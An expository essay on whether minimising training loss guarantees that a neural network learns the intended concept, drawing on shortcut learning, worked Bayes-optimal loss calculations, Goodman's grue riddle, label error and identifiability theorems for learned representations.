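# Does minimising training loss ensure that a model learns the intended concept?

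## What it means for a model to learn the intended concept

In machine learning, an automatic procedure adjusts a general-purpose program, the *model*, using examples of a task paired with the right answers, so programmers don't have to write out the rules. The procedure lowers the *training loss*, a number that measures how far the model's answers on the examples are from the right ones. Designers usually also want the model's output to depend on a particular property, the *intended concept*, such as whether an X-ray shows a tumour or whether a chatbot's reply is honest.

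A program for recognising cows might be trained on photographs that people have labelled "cow" or "no cow". If most of the cows stand on grass, a model could label the photographs correctly by detecting the animal, but it could also get nearly all of them right by detecting the grass. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, ran three photographs of cows through a commercial image-labelling service. For cows on an Alpine pasture, the service returned "cow", "pasture" and "grass", each with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow by the sea, its top five labels included water, beach and seashore but no animal, and another seaside picture got "mammal" but not "cow". Three pictures are weak evidence, and outsiders do not know which photographs the service was trained on. Still, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, found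 the pattern common enough to make the cow one of their leading examples, along with the reverse error, in which a network may label an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep.

### What training does

Most of the models at issue are neural networks. A network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers, the weights, adds them up and passes the sum through a fixed function. A photograph enters as pixel values, and out comes a number that one can read as the probability of "cow". A *loss function* ℓ compares this number with the label. For n photographs x₁ … xₙ with labels y₁ … yₙ, the training loss of a model f is the average

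L(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ).

Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* describes how training lowers the loss in a cycle of two passes. In the forward pass, the network produces answers for a batch of photographs, and the training program adds up the losses. In the backward pass, the program works out whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the loss, and shifts the weight a little in that direction. This process, called *gradient descent*, repeats until further rounds bring hardly any improvement. The designers' concept of a cow influences training only through the labels, and in photographs where cows and grass always appear together, the labels fit both concepts.

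The *training distribution* is the source of the photographs, including the pastures and the photographers' habits. Designers usually set aside some photographs from the same source, and the model's *held-out accuracy* is the share of these that it labels correctly. A *feature* is anything that a network can compute from a photograph and use for its answer, such as the amount of green in the lower half or an outline with four legs. Google uses the word more narrowly, for an input variable. A *shortcut feature*, such as grass, predicts the label in the training data but is not the intended concept.

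### What having a concept amounts to

Philosophers have not agreed on what concepts are. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, sets this dispute aside and asks what concepts enable their holders to do. One ability is sorting cases. Someone with the concept of a metro can tell, fairly competently, which transport systems are metros. Another is performing tasks. A child with the concept of addition can solve sums she has never seen. On this view, having a concept is a matter of degree, since the same child may add positive numbers correctly but fail with negative ones. A person with the concept of a cow can also count a herd or guess what the animal will eat. A classifier with a single output performs no such additional tasks, so the concept can only help it produce the label.

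Having a concept includes being able to misapply it, which requires a standard of correctness. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) reviews accounts of where that standard might come from. On one account, it is enough that other people can assess the answers. On another, a state inside the network has the function of representing cows if training selected it for that effect, so its activation by a horse is an error. The second account doesn't settle what the cow classifier's state represents, because training selected the state for lowering the loss. If it lowered the loss by detecting grass, there is as much reason to say it represents grass as cows, and missing a cow on the beach is a mistake only by the designers' standard. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge this dependence on the designers when they write that the intended solution is "clearly in the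 eye of the beholder".

We might look for the concept in the network's *representation* of each photograph, which is what researchers call the pattern of activity the photograph produces in the units. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) distinguish several meanings of "representation". In the loosest sense, an internal state represents whatever it carries information about, as a heart rate represents excitement. A stricter sense requires the information to be relevant to the system's goals, or to be in a format that later stages could use. Researchers often check the format by testing whether a simple classifier can read the information from the state. An even stricter sense requires the system to actually use the information, since a state can carry useful, readable information that has no effect on behaviour.

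Freiesleben's own definition includes the demand for use. A part U of a model represents a learned concept C on two conditions:

1. Coactivation: U becomes active when the input is an instance of C.
2. Functional role: removing or manipulating U takes away or changes the part that C plays in the prediction.

Finding units that become active for cows, or units that the network relies on to label cows, is not enough alone to show that it has learned the concept. If units become active for cows but engineers can switch them off without changing a single label, they carry information that the network does not use. If switching them off makes the labels wrong but they become active for any green field, they represent pasture at best.

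Freiesleben sorts the features that a network might use to tell sweaters from shoes. Definitional features, such as the object's shape, make the thing what it is. Other features are likely signs of the class, some of which people use (shoelaces) and some of which they do not (the fine texture typical of sweaters). Spurious features, such as a colour or a background, belong to the particular data set and are neither necessary nor likely signs of the class. For cows, body shape comes closest to a definitional feature (strictly, an animal is a cow because of its ancestry, which no photograph shows). An udder is a likely sign that people use, and some statistical regularity in the hide might be one that they do not. Grass fits the scheme badly. It is not part of a cow, but cows also stand on it outside the data set, and Geirhos and colleagues note that people, too, react faster to objects in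 their expected surroundings. Grass is a shortcut because the designers do not want the answer to depend on it.

Networks seem to use features foreign to people. The evidence comes from *adversarial examples*, inputs changed slightly, usually imperceptibly, so that the model gives a wrong answer. In a well-known case that Freiesleben reproduces, adding faint noise to an image changes a classifier's label from "panda" to "gibbon". Experiments by Ilyas and colleagues suggest that some of these foreign features also predict the label in new photographs, so they need not be bad.

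### Four claims about a trained model

When somebody announces that a network has learned to recognise cows, the announcement can mean any of the following:

1. The training loss is low.
2. Held-out accuracy is high.
3. The answers stay right on inputs that break the usual correlations.
4. An internal variable plays the concept's role.

A low training loss is the easiest of these to establish, since the training program reports it. It shows only that the model reproduces the labels the designers supplied. Freiesleben points out that networks can fit even random noise perfectly. A network that has memorised labels assigned by coin flip has a training loss near zero but does no better than chance on new photographs.

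Held-out accuracy exposes that sort of memorising. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) explains that the average error on the held-out photographs estimates the expected error, R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], which is the error the model would make on average over endless further draws from the same distribution. The estimate is sound if the held-out photographs are independent of the model, are independent draws from one unchanging distribution, and are numerous enough. (Google describes independent draws from an unchanging distribution as a useful construct that is almost never found exactly in the real world.) Even when these conditions hold, concluding that the model can recognise cows requires two assumptions that more photographs from the same pastures cannot establish: that the photographs and labels capture what recognising cows consists in, and that the result would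 survive other reasonable ways of posing the task.

In a toy example, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to distinguish stars from moons. In the training images, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement but did no better than random guessing when the shapes appeared elsewhere. It could have passed the held-out test by using shape, the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) or location, and no test on similar images could have shown which rule it used.

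Photographs of real animals show the same gap, though less cleanly. Beery and colleagues trained a classifier on pictures from automatic wildlife cameras. It mislabelled 19% of animal pictures from the camera sites it had trained on and 41% from new sites in the same region. When the researchers cropped each picture to the animal, the error rates fell to 8% and 20%. The rate at new sites was still more than double the rate at familiar ones, so the wider scenery cannot fully explain the gap. Lighting and camera type also vary between sites.

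Newer models still have this problem. In *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026), Bersch, Tran and Roig cut objects out of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds that suited them less and less. Accuracy fell in all 35 vision models, by roughly 9 to 19 percentage points from the best-matched backgrounds to the worst. Six representative models named the right object in 13.3% of pictures that showed only the background. But accuracy fell by no more than about 12 to 16 points when objects were placed on plain black, white or noise backgrounds, so these models rely mainly on the object and partly on its surroundings. Surroundings do not always help. *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026) tested the models LLaVA and InternVL. LLaVA recognised 62% of objects in their full scene and 71% without it, while InternVL did better with the scene.

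A score below chance is more informative than a drop in accuracy. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) describes a task in which models had to judge whether two photographs show the same individual animal. When the testers paired different animals that matched in pose, lighting and background, 17 of 18 models scored below chance. Guessing would have put them at chance, so something systematic must have lowered their scores. The obvious candidate is overall resemblance, which the testers had made a sign of the wrong answer. This is a *cue-conflict test*, which uses inputs where the intended concept and a shortcut feature call for different answers.

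Even a model that passes every such test need not contain a variable for "cow". Each test breaks only correlations that somebody thought of. A network might pass by adding up evidence from horns, hooves, hide and muzzle, even when one of them is missing, without any variable before the output that stands for the animal. The output unit itself counts only trivially, since it is active for cows and the answer disappears without it. Saying that a model has a variable for "cow" is informative only if the variable comes earlier and later stages of the network depend on it. To support that claim, researchers have to examine the network's internal variables and intervene on them. The evidence that a model can answer correctly without such a variable is so far indirect. Freiesleben cites work in which removing units that seemed to match a concept lowered performance on single classes by only about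 8% on average, which is evidence against the concept being held in single units but not against a variable spread over many.

A model can also contain information about the object and still give the wrong answer. In one vision transformer, a network that processes an image in small patches, Bersch and colleagues found pictures for which many patches pointed to the right object but the final output did not. The coactivation was therefore at least partly present without the functional role. A simple re-ranking based on the patch evidence raised accuracy by 5.7 points on the pictures they had analysed.

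### Does a hard task require the concept?

Many researchers expect a network that does a hard task well to have the concepts that people use for it. As Freiesleben reconstructs the reasoning, people rely on concepts to recognise objects or write grammatical sentences, and networks now do the same things, so networks must have developed the same concepts. This argument holds only if complex tasks can't be solved without those concepts, an assumption that Freiesleben and König (2023) state and reject in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*

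Some findings support this expectation. AI Impacts' *Do neural networks learn human concepts?*, a short page that calls the matter an open question, quotes two of them. McGrath and colleagues probed the chess program AlphaZero for a broad range of human chess concepts and report when and where these appear in its network. Olah and colleagues describe an image network whose dog-head detector can be seen forming from eyes, snout, fur and tongue. Freiesleben adds that engineers routinely reuse parts of a trained network for a new task, with excellent results from little data. This would fail if the parts computed only spurious features, so it shows that the features are general, though not that they match human concepts.

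The opposite expectation starts from the mathematics of the loss. If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, the predictor with the lowest expected loss gives each input x the label y for which P(Y = y | X = x) is greatest. On this view, a network only estimates these conditional probabilities, such as how often images with similar pixels are labelled "cow", and it can use any feature that improves the estimate, including grass. Freiesleben and König give further reasons for doubt. People share concepts partly because they have to talk to one another, and each person faces many different tasks, but training a classifier usually involves neither. Shortcuts also make abstract concepts unnecessary for simple classifications. Freiesleben himself thinks networks probably learn some human concepts and some others, and he speculates that far more of the concepts useful for prediction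 are non-human than human.

These expectations are more compatible than they seem. A network might well estimate the probability of "cow" using a variable for cows. The disagreement is over whether a good estimate requires one, and that must depend on the task. Freiesleben is more hopeful about models that generate images or text than about classifiers, because generating something takes a richer set of concepts than classifying it. The argument from communication also looks weaker for language models, since their training text consists largely of people communicating. Neither consideration helps much with the cow classifier. Whether it needs a variable for cows depends on how many training photographs show cows off grass or grass without cows, and on how much those photographs add to the loss of a model that relies on grass.

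## What a minimal loss settles and what it leaves open

A cow detector and a grass detector give different answers for a cow on a beach and for a meadow with no cows. Probability theory shows how much such pictures affect the loss. The starting point is the Bayes optimal predictor, which has the lowest possible expected loss on the training distribution.

### The best possible predictor

Write Y = 1 if a photograph shows a cow and Y = 0 if it does not, and let the loss be the squared difference between Y and the model's answer a. For a given input x, the expected loss splits into two parts:

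E[(Y − a)² | X = x] = Var(Y | X = x) + (E[Y | X = x] − a)².

The first part is the spread of the labels for that input, which does not depend on the answer a. The second part is zero when a equals E[Y | X = x], the *conditional expectation* of the label, so that is the best answer. When the labels are 0 and 1, this expectation equals P(Y = 1 | X = x), the probability that a picture with these pixels shows a cow.

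Engineers more often train classifiers on the *log loss*. If the model gives "cow" the probability q, its loss is −ln q for a picture with a cow and −ln(1 − q) for one without. Where the true probability is p, the expected loss is −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q). Setting the derivative to zero gives q = p, so the conditional probability is again the best output. The expected loss is then the entropy −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which measures how uncertain the label still is given x. A model that always outputs 50% has a log loss of ln 2, or about 0.693 nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

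The most probable label is the best answer when all errors count the same, but designers may give some errors more weight than others. Freiesleben notes that one might think it worse to mistake a leopard for an elephant than for a cheetah. If overlooking a tumour is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the best answer is "tumour" whenever its probability exceeds 1/11. In every case, the best predictor depends only on P(Y | X) and the weight given to each error.

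Minimising loss therefore doesn't favour causes of the target over other predictors. Freiesleben points out that a network learning from a single distribution exploits effects of the target and spurious correlations just as much as causes. He mentions a credit model that an applicant could sway by buying a bird. If people with more pets do repay their loans more often, and the other entries on the form don't account for the difference, then a model with minimal loss has to use the number of pets, even though getting a bird doesn't make an applicant better able to repay.

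Real networks may not reach this ideal. A network with more weights than training examples can fit the examples perfectly in infinitely many ways, most of them far from the best predictor. According to Freiesleben, the standard theorems of statistical learning theory give no guarantee for function classes as flexible as neural networks. But he takes the practical success of these networks as evidence that they approximate the best predictor well in many settings. If he is right, a successful network behaves roughly like the best predictor on familiar inputs.

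A minimal loss does not determine how a model behaves on inputs outside the training distribution. The expected loss is a sum over inputs of P(x) times the loss at x, so an input that the training distribution never produces contributes zero, whatever the model answers. For continuous inputs, the same is true of regions where the probability density is zero. If the training distribution contains pasture photographs but no beach photographs, two models can agree on every pasture photograph, disagree on every beach photograph, and both have the minimal loss. Freiesleben notes that some adversarial attacks probe such regions, where the model has to extrapolate.

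A case that is very rare in the training data affects the average loss almost as little as one that never appears. Suppose that one training photograph in 100,000 shows a cow on a beach, and that the model gives "cow" a probability of only 0.001 there. The loss on that picture is 6.9 nats, but it adds only 0.00007 to the average. Giving the correct label a probability of 99.99% instead of 100% on all the ordinary pictures would add more, about 0.0001.

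### When the shortcut lowers the loss

Now suppose that the training distribution contains many pictures in which shape and background conflict. Half the photographs show cows. The visible shape indicates the right class in 90% of pictures. In the rest it misleads, for example because a fence half hides the cow or a horse stands at an odd angle. The background indicates the right class in 95% of pictures. Given the class, the two cues are independent, so the background is equally likely to mislead whether or not the shape does.

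Independence lets us multiply the odds. A cow-like shape favours "cow" by 9 to 1 (0.9 against 0.1), and grass favours it by 19 to 1. When both point to a cow, the odds are 171 to 1, a probability of 99.4%. When they disagree, the odds are 19 to 9 for whatever the background indicates, a probability of 67.9%. The two agree in 86% of pictures (both are right in 85.5% and both wrong in 0.5%) and disagree in 14%. The entropy is 0.036 nats where they agree and 0.628 where they disagree, so the lowest possible log loss is

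0.86 × 0.036 + 0.14 × 0.628 ≈ 0.119 nats.

The same calculation for each feature alone gives the other rows of the table. The last column is for a hypothetical new set of pictures in which every background is misleading, because none of the cows are on grass and all the pictures without cows show grass.

| Best predictor using | Log loss (nats) | Accuracy on the training distribution | Accuracy when every background misleads |
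|---|---|---|---|
| Shape alone | 0.325 | 90% | 90% |
| Background alone | 0.199 | 95% | 0% |
| Both | 0.119 | 95% | 0% |

The predictor with the lowest loss gets every one of the new pictures wrong. In nine out of ten, the shape indicates the right answer but the background outweighs it, and in the rest both indicate the wrong one. Its log loss rises to about 1.54 nats, more than twice that of a model that always answers 50%. Even under a less extreme change, with cows and everything else appearing equally often on and off grass, its accuracy would be 50%, against 90% for the predictor that uses shape alone.

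Anyone choosing between these models by training loss would choose the one that uses both features, and held-out accuracy would support the choice. Yet going from shape alone to both features cuts the loss by almost two thirds, while shape stops influencing the label and affects only how confident the model is. Adding shape to a model that uses only the background also lowers the loss, so a lower loss can mean either more or less reliance on the concept, and the loss alone does not show which.

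It is rational for the best predictor to use the background, because the visible shape leaves some doubt about the class. A farmer looking through fog would also do well to consider the surroundings, as long as cows keep to their usual places. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026), which concerns programs that predict how well different algorithms will do on a problem, defines a spurious feature as one that during training carries information about the label that the core feature lacks, but during deployment carries none. In the cow example, this extra information amounts to 0.325 − 0.119 = 0.206 nats, all of which a model gives up if it ignores the background.

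The result depends on how often each feature is right. If the background were right in only 80% of pictures, the best predictor would always choose the class indicated by the shape, but it would still use the background to adjust its confidence, lowering its loss from 0.325 to 0.252. If the shape were always right, a predictor could reach zero loss from shape alone, and the background could add nothing. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) treats this case, with a perfectly informative core feature and an imperfect spurious one, as one of the most canonical. Minimising expected loss then favours the intended concept, but minimising training loss does not guarantee this, because a network could rely on the background and memorise the exceptions.

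How far a model relies on a shortcut has to be measured separately, with a cue-conflict test. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) proposes a measure that uses two kinds of picture pairs: those with the same class but different backgrounds, and those with the same background but different classes. For each kind, the measure takes how often the model gives both pictures the same label and subtracts how often they really belong to the same class. Half the difference between the two results is the *shortcut bias*, which runs from 0 to 1. The predictor that uses both features has a bias of 1 despite its 95% accuracy, because it gives different labels to the pictures in every pair of the first kind and the same label to those in every pair of the second.

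However, the measure does not distinguish reliance on the background from ordinary error. By the same arithmetic, the predictor that uses shape alone has a bias of 0.18, even though it does not use the background, because its mistakes also separate or lump together some of the pairs. Li and colleagues prove that, where a core feature exists, every model with an accuracy strictly between 0 and 1 has some shortcut feature. The same flaw makes this theorem less alarming than it sounds, since a "feature" that equals the model's own answer satisfies the definition.

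### Features that agree on every example

In the worked example the loss favoured the background. If shape and background agree in every training picture, it favours neither. There are four combinations of cow-like or other shape with grass or other background, and the training pictures contain only two of them: cow shape with grass, and other shape without. A model may label the two missing combinations as it likes, which leaves four rules:

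- answer "cow" if the shape is a cow's;
- answer "cow" if there is grass;
- answer "cow" only if both hold;
- answer "cow" if either holds.

All four rules have exactly the same training loss and held-out accuracy. The number of such rules grows very fast with the number of features that always agree. There are 64 with three features and more than a billion with five. The network that learned to tell stars from moons by their position was in this situation.

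Something other than the loss must then determine which rule the network learns. Researchers call whatever makes a training method reach one well-fitting solution rather than another its *inductive bias*, and it may not lead to the intended concept. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves this in one simplified setting, where the intended rule combines two inputs and the spurious feature is simpler. When the spurious correlation is at its strongest, the spurious feature competes with the intended one and eventually suppresses it.

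Once the training set contains one correctly labelled picture of a cow on a beach, the pure grass rule no longer has the minimal loss. But "cow if either holds" still fits, and so does the grass rule with that one picture memorised. To exclude the other three rules in the list, the designers need both missing combinations, and enough pictures of each that learning the shape is easier than memorising the exceptions.

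An older version of this difficulty arises in Rudolf Carnap's *Der logische Aufbau der Welt* (1928). Carnap tried to reconstruct qualities such as colours using only the fact that some experiences partly resemble others. His method groups together all the experiences that resemble one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* describes a case Goodman found in which this method fails. If green occurs only in experiences that also contain black, then all the experiences that share green also share black, and the method finds a group for black but none for green. Goodman called this the "constant companionship difficulty". The cow classifier can face the same difficulty even with labels, if cows always appear alongside some other feature in its training photographs.

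### Grue

Goodman later gave the problem its general form. Suppose every emerald examined so far is green, and let t be some future time. The evidence seems to support the hypothesis that all emeralds are green. Goodman then defined a thing as *grue* if it is examined before t and is green, or is not examined before t and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is therefore grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are grue" exactly as well as "all emeralds are green". But the hypotheses differ about emeralds first examined after t, which would be blue if they were grue. One could define infinitely many such predicates that fit all past data but give conflicting predictions about the future.

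This "new riddle of induction" differs from David Hume's old one, which asks why we may expect past regularities to continue at all. As *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* (2025) explains, Goodman accepts that Hume's riddle has no answer. He asks why we regard only some of the equally well-supported hypotheses as legitimate guesses. He calls predicates that we may extend to new cases *projectible*.

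The riddle applies to the classifier if we replace "examined before t" with "drawn from the training distribution". Let a picture be *crass* if it comes from the training pastures and shows a cow, or comes from anywhere else and shows grass. In the training data, "crass" and "cow" apply to the same pictures, so classifying by either gives the same loss.

Goodman argues that whether a word's definition mentions a time depends on the language one starts from, so we cannot reject "grue" because its definition mentions one. Let *bleen* things be those examined before t and blue, or not so examined and green. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would define green as "grue if examined before t, and otherwise bleen", and would find our word the contrived one. *Methodological Blind Spots in Machine Learning Fairness* (2019) describes Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation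 that fits, as learning theory's answer to Goodman. But *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) reports Goodman's reply that "simple" and "complicated" also depend on the language.

This problem is more than a philosopher's trick, though it can look like one in the emerald example. When cows and grass always appear together in the classifier's training data, the crass pictures are just the pictures with grass in them, so a predicate that sounds absurd when defined in terms of cows has an ordinary name. A network starts from pixels, and "mostly green in the lower half" may well be a shorter description in pixels than any description of a cow.

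Goodman's own solution was *entrenchment*. When two hypotheses have the same record of success, he favours the one whose predicates people have used more in past predictions. People have used "green" in many predictions and "grue" in hardly any, so the "green" hypothesis wins. This describes what people do, but Buckner (2020) observes in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* that, for all we know, our habits reflect a historical accident.

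The American philosopher W. V. Quine tried to show that they do not. His *Natural Kinds* (1969) traces our preference for green to an "innate flair that we have for natural kinds", that is, for the groupings that occur in nature. In a passage that the web page *Evolution Quotes* (2012) reproduces, he says our sense of similarity is presumably a product of natural selection, insofar as it fits the regularities of nature well enough for our simple predictions to succeed. Ancestors who grouped green things together did better than they would have by grouping grue things. Quine adds that this sense of similarity changes as a person matures, and that science eventually replaces it with its own standards.

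This is a plausible account of why people prefer "green", but it gives the designers of the cow classifier little reassurance, because a network has no such ancestry. Engineers can build in a few of the assumptions that suit natural images, such as by connecting only neighbouring units in the early layers, but a patch of grass satisfies those assumptions as well as a cow does. Buckner adds that Quine gave only a practical reason for trusting our sense of similarity, and never showed that predicates foreign to us could not be projectible too. Adversarial examples raise the question of whether the foreign features that networks use are projectible.

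Quine's answer also doesn't solve the cow problem, for a simpler reason. It explains why we ignore bizarre predicates, but grass is an ordinary category that our ancestors had good reason to notice. The grass rule is wrong only because the designers wanted the model to identify cows.

### When the labels stand for something else

All of this assumes that the labels are correct, but the raters who supply them can make consistent mistakes. Suppose that people label photographs "tree" or "no tree" by looking for a trunk, bark and leaves, and that a well-made plastic tree fools them every time. The model with the lowest loss predicts whether raters will call something a tree, so it outputs P(label = "tree" | X = x), which is close to 1 for a picture of a plastic tree. A model that recognises the plastic and answers "no tree" with 99% confidence has a loss of 4.6 nats on each such picture. If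 one picture in a hundred shows a plastic tree, this adds 0.046 nats to its average loss.

This is worse than the case of features that always agree, where a model could learn the intended concept and still minimise the loss. Here, learning the concept increases the loss wherever raters err, and more labels from the same raters strengthen the effect. The problem also arises in more ordinary cases than the plastic trees. *Methodological Blind Spots in Machine Learning Fairness* mentions police forces that might use arrest records to predict where crimes will occur. An arrest requires a police officer as well as an offence, so a model that predicts arrests perfectly has partly learned where the police patrol. Similarly, a chatbot trained on people's judgements of honesty is trained to give answers that those people judge honest.

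The best reply concedes the mathematics and disputes how much it matters. To begin with, random mistakes do little harm. If raters flip each label with the same probability η, whatever the picture shows, then

P(label = "tree" | x) = η + (1 − 2η) P(tree | x),

and as long as η is below one half, the more probable label is still the true one. Only systematic mistakes count, and designers can often correct those by giving the raters more to go on. A botanist can touch the leaves, and a biopsy can replace a radiologist's reading of a scan. It is also hard to say what "actually a tree" means beyond what people would conclude after all the checks they would accept as relevant. Perhaps that process has no definite end point, in which case nobody can fault a model for missing it. And a model that predicts raters well may need to represent trees on the way, since the usual reason why people call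 something a tree is that it is one.

The reply seems to me sufficient for cows and trees, and for tumours wherever a biopsy is available. It is weaker where nobody can carry out the better check, or where a model can detect things its raters cannot. The designers then have no correct labels for the disputed cases. Asking the model for "what is actually true" instead of "what people would say" doesn't help unless training has already given it a reason to treat the two phrases differently. Even a model that represents trees separately from people's opinions about trees will get a lower loss by outputting the opinions.

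## When training provably recovers a concept

When two features agree on every training example, minimising the loss does not determine which one the model uses. But some theorems show that training must recover certain hidden variables if the data were generated in a particular way. These theorems rely on *identifiability*, which means that every model with the minimal loss has the same representation, apart from a specified set of differences considered harmless.

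The property cannot hold for a network's weights. Chatterjee and Sudijono (2025), in *Non-identifiability distinguishes Neural Networks among Parametric Models*, point out that exchanging units within a layer, along with their connections, leaves the output as it was. With the common ReLU units, which pass on positive sums and turn negative ones into zero, one can also double the weights going into a unit and halve those coming out. The theorems therefore concern the activity of the units, and they usually allow one or more of these differences between models:

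- The units may come in a different order. A concept that has its own unit in one model then has one in every model, and a few labelled pictures are enough to find it.
- The units may differ in scale or sign. High activity might mean "cow" in one model and "no cow" in another, and again a few labelled pictures show which.
- An invertible linear map may relate the two representations, so that each unit in one model is a weighted sum of the units in the other. The concept then need not have a unit of its own. But if some weighted sum gives the concept in one model, another weighted sum gives it in the other, and a *probe*, a small classifier trained to read a concept from a representation, can look for it.

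Some theorems compare trained models only with one another, so they can hold even if every model detects grass instead of the intended concept. Others compare a trained model with the hidden variables that produced the data, which is closer to what the designers want to know.

### Why unlabelled data are not enough

Suppose that a process g produces each photograph from two hidden quantities, the size of the animal in the frame (z₁) and the brightness of the scene (z₂). The two quantities are independent, and each follows a standard normal distribution. A model is trained without labels to find two variables and a process that would produce the same photographs equally often. Its loss measures how improbable the training photographs are under the model.

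The joint density of the two quantities is (1/2π) exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2). It depends only on the distance from the origin, so rotating the axes does not change it. A rotation by 45 degrees gives

r₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and r₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2,

which are again independent standard normal variables. A second model can use r₁ and r₂ as its hidden variables, rotate them back and then apply g. It produces exactly the same pictures with the same frequencies, so no amount of data will give it a different loss. Yet neither of its variables is size. Anyone who took r₁ > 0 to mean "larger than average" would be right in only 75% of pictures.

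A linear probe could undo this rotation, but it could not undo a rotation whose angle grows with the distance from the origin, which also leaves the distribution unchanged. The same problem arises with almost any continuous variables, not just normal ones, because one can stretch them until they are normal, rotate them, and reverse the stretching.

Independent component analysis is the task of recovering independent hidden variables from their mixtures. In 1999, Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed that it has no unique solution when the mixing may be nonlinear. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018), Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved a related result for *disentangled* representations, in which each variable follows one factor, such as size. For two or more independent factors with a probability density, infinitely many one-to-one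 transformations preserve their distribution while making every new variable depend on every original factor.

The theorem leaves open whether real networks tend to learn the disentangled solution anyway. Locatello and colleagues tested this by training more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven data sets. The random starting point and the training settings seemed to matter more than the method, and they found no way to identify the good models without labels for the true factors.

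### What an additional variable contributes

The rotated model fails once the pictures come from different known settings. Suppose two cameras took them. Size and brightness both have variance 1 at the first camera, as before, but at the second the variance of size is 4 while that of brightness is still 1. The covariance of r₁ and r₂ at the second camera is (1 − 4)/2 = −1.5, so they are no longer independent there. A model that must keep its variables independent at each camera cannot use r₁ and r₂.

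Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, turned this idea into a theorem. The extra variable can be a camera, a time or a class label. They assume that

- different hidden values lead to different pictures, apart from some added noise;
- within each setting, the n hidden variables are independent, and each follows a distribution from a standard family with k parameters that vary between settings;
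- there are at least nk + 1 settings, and their parameters differ in enough independent ways.

A model that reproduces the data exactly then recovers the hidden variables up to a separate transformation of each one and a linear map. Under mild further conditions, the linear map reduces to a reordering. In the cameras example, n = 2 and k = 1, so the theorem requires three cameras. It needs that many because it also has to exclude nonlinear mixtures. The proof takes the difference between the log-probabilities of one picture in two settings. The unknown process g contributes the same amount to both, so it cancels, leaving a set of linear equations between the true variables and the learned ones.

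However, if the hidden variables are normal and only their averages change between settings, the data still don't rule out the rotation. For example, a second camera that showed larger animals on average, with the same spread of sizes, would not help, because r₁ and r₂ would still be independent at both cameras.

In simulations, Khemakhem and colleagues' method recovered variables whose mean correlation with the true ones was above 0.95, while three methods that did not use the settings failed. In another simulation, the researchers tested an older method that learns by classifying observations by the setting they came from. When they made one observed variable sufficient to tell the settings apart, this method classified accurately without recovering the hidden variables. It also had a proof of identifiability, but the proof assumes infinite data, and with finite data the network could classify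 accurately using a shortcut.

### What class labels contribute

Most classifiers and language models calculate probabilities the same way. The network turns an input x into a list of M numbers, f(x), its final representation of x. Each possible answer y has a list of M weights, g(y). The model sets P(y | x) proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)), where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products.

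Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that two such models with the same probabilities have the same representation up to an invertible linear map. Take two answers a and b. The logarithm of P(a | x)/P(b | x) is f(x)·(g(a) − g(b)). If a second model, with f′ and g′, gives the same probabilities, then

f′(x)·(g′(a) − g′(b)) = f(x)·(g(a) − g(b)).

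Each pair of answers gives one such equation. With M pairs whose weight differences are linearly independent, we can solve for f′(x) and get f′(x) = A f(x), where the matrix A is the same for every input.

The proof needs at least M + 1 possible answers, where M is the number of entries in the representation. Language models easily meet this condition. GPT-2, for example, chooses among about 50,000 word pieces, and its representation has far fewer entries. A cow classifier has two answers, so the theorem covers it only if M = 1. The representation is then a single number proportional to the log-odds of "cow". If the last layer has 512 units, the answers determine the activity along one direction but not along the other 511.

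Even when the condition holds, the theorem only compares trained models with one another. In the earlier example where the background outweighed the shape, every model with minimal loss computes the same log-odds, and the background determines the label in all of them.

*Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues, 2024) relates a classifier's representation to the true variables behind its data, under assumptions about how the data arise. Each picture is generated from hidden variables z, which lie on a sphere. Each class c has a direction v_c in the same space, and the z of its pictures cluster around that direction with density proportional to exp(κ v_c·z), where κ sets how tight the cluster is. Different values of z must give different pictures, and the class directions must be numerous and spread out. Under these assumptions,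 a classifier that minimises the log loss exactly has a representation that is a linear map of z.

If the classes are equally common, Bayes' rule makes P(c | x) proportional to exp(κ v_c·z). The classifier uses the same formula, so it would give these probabilities if its representation were z and its weights were κv_c. Any classifier with the minimal loss gives the same probabilities, so by Roeder and colleagues' comparison of ratios, its representation differs from z only by a linear map.

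The conclusion is surprisingly strong because the labels hardly matter. A network that learns to distinguish many classes would encode the animals' pose and position in a form that a probe can read, even if the labels don't include them. But it would encode any background variable in z equally well. The theorem therefore supports the claim that a probe can read the concept, but leaves open how much the network's answer depends on it. It also guarantees little for a classifier with two classes, because two classes define only one difference between directions.

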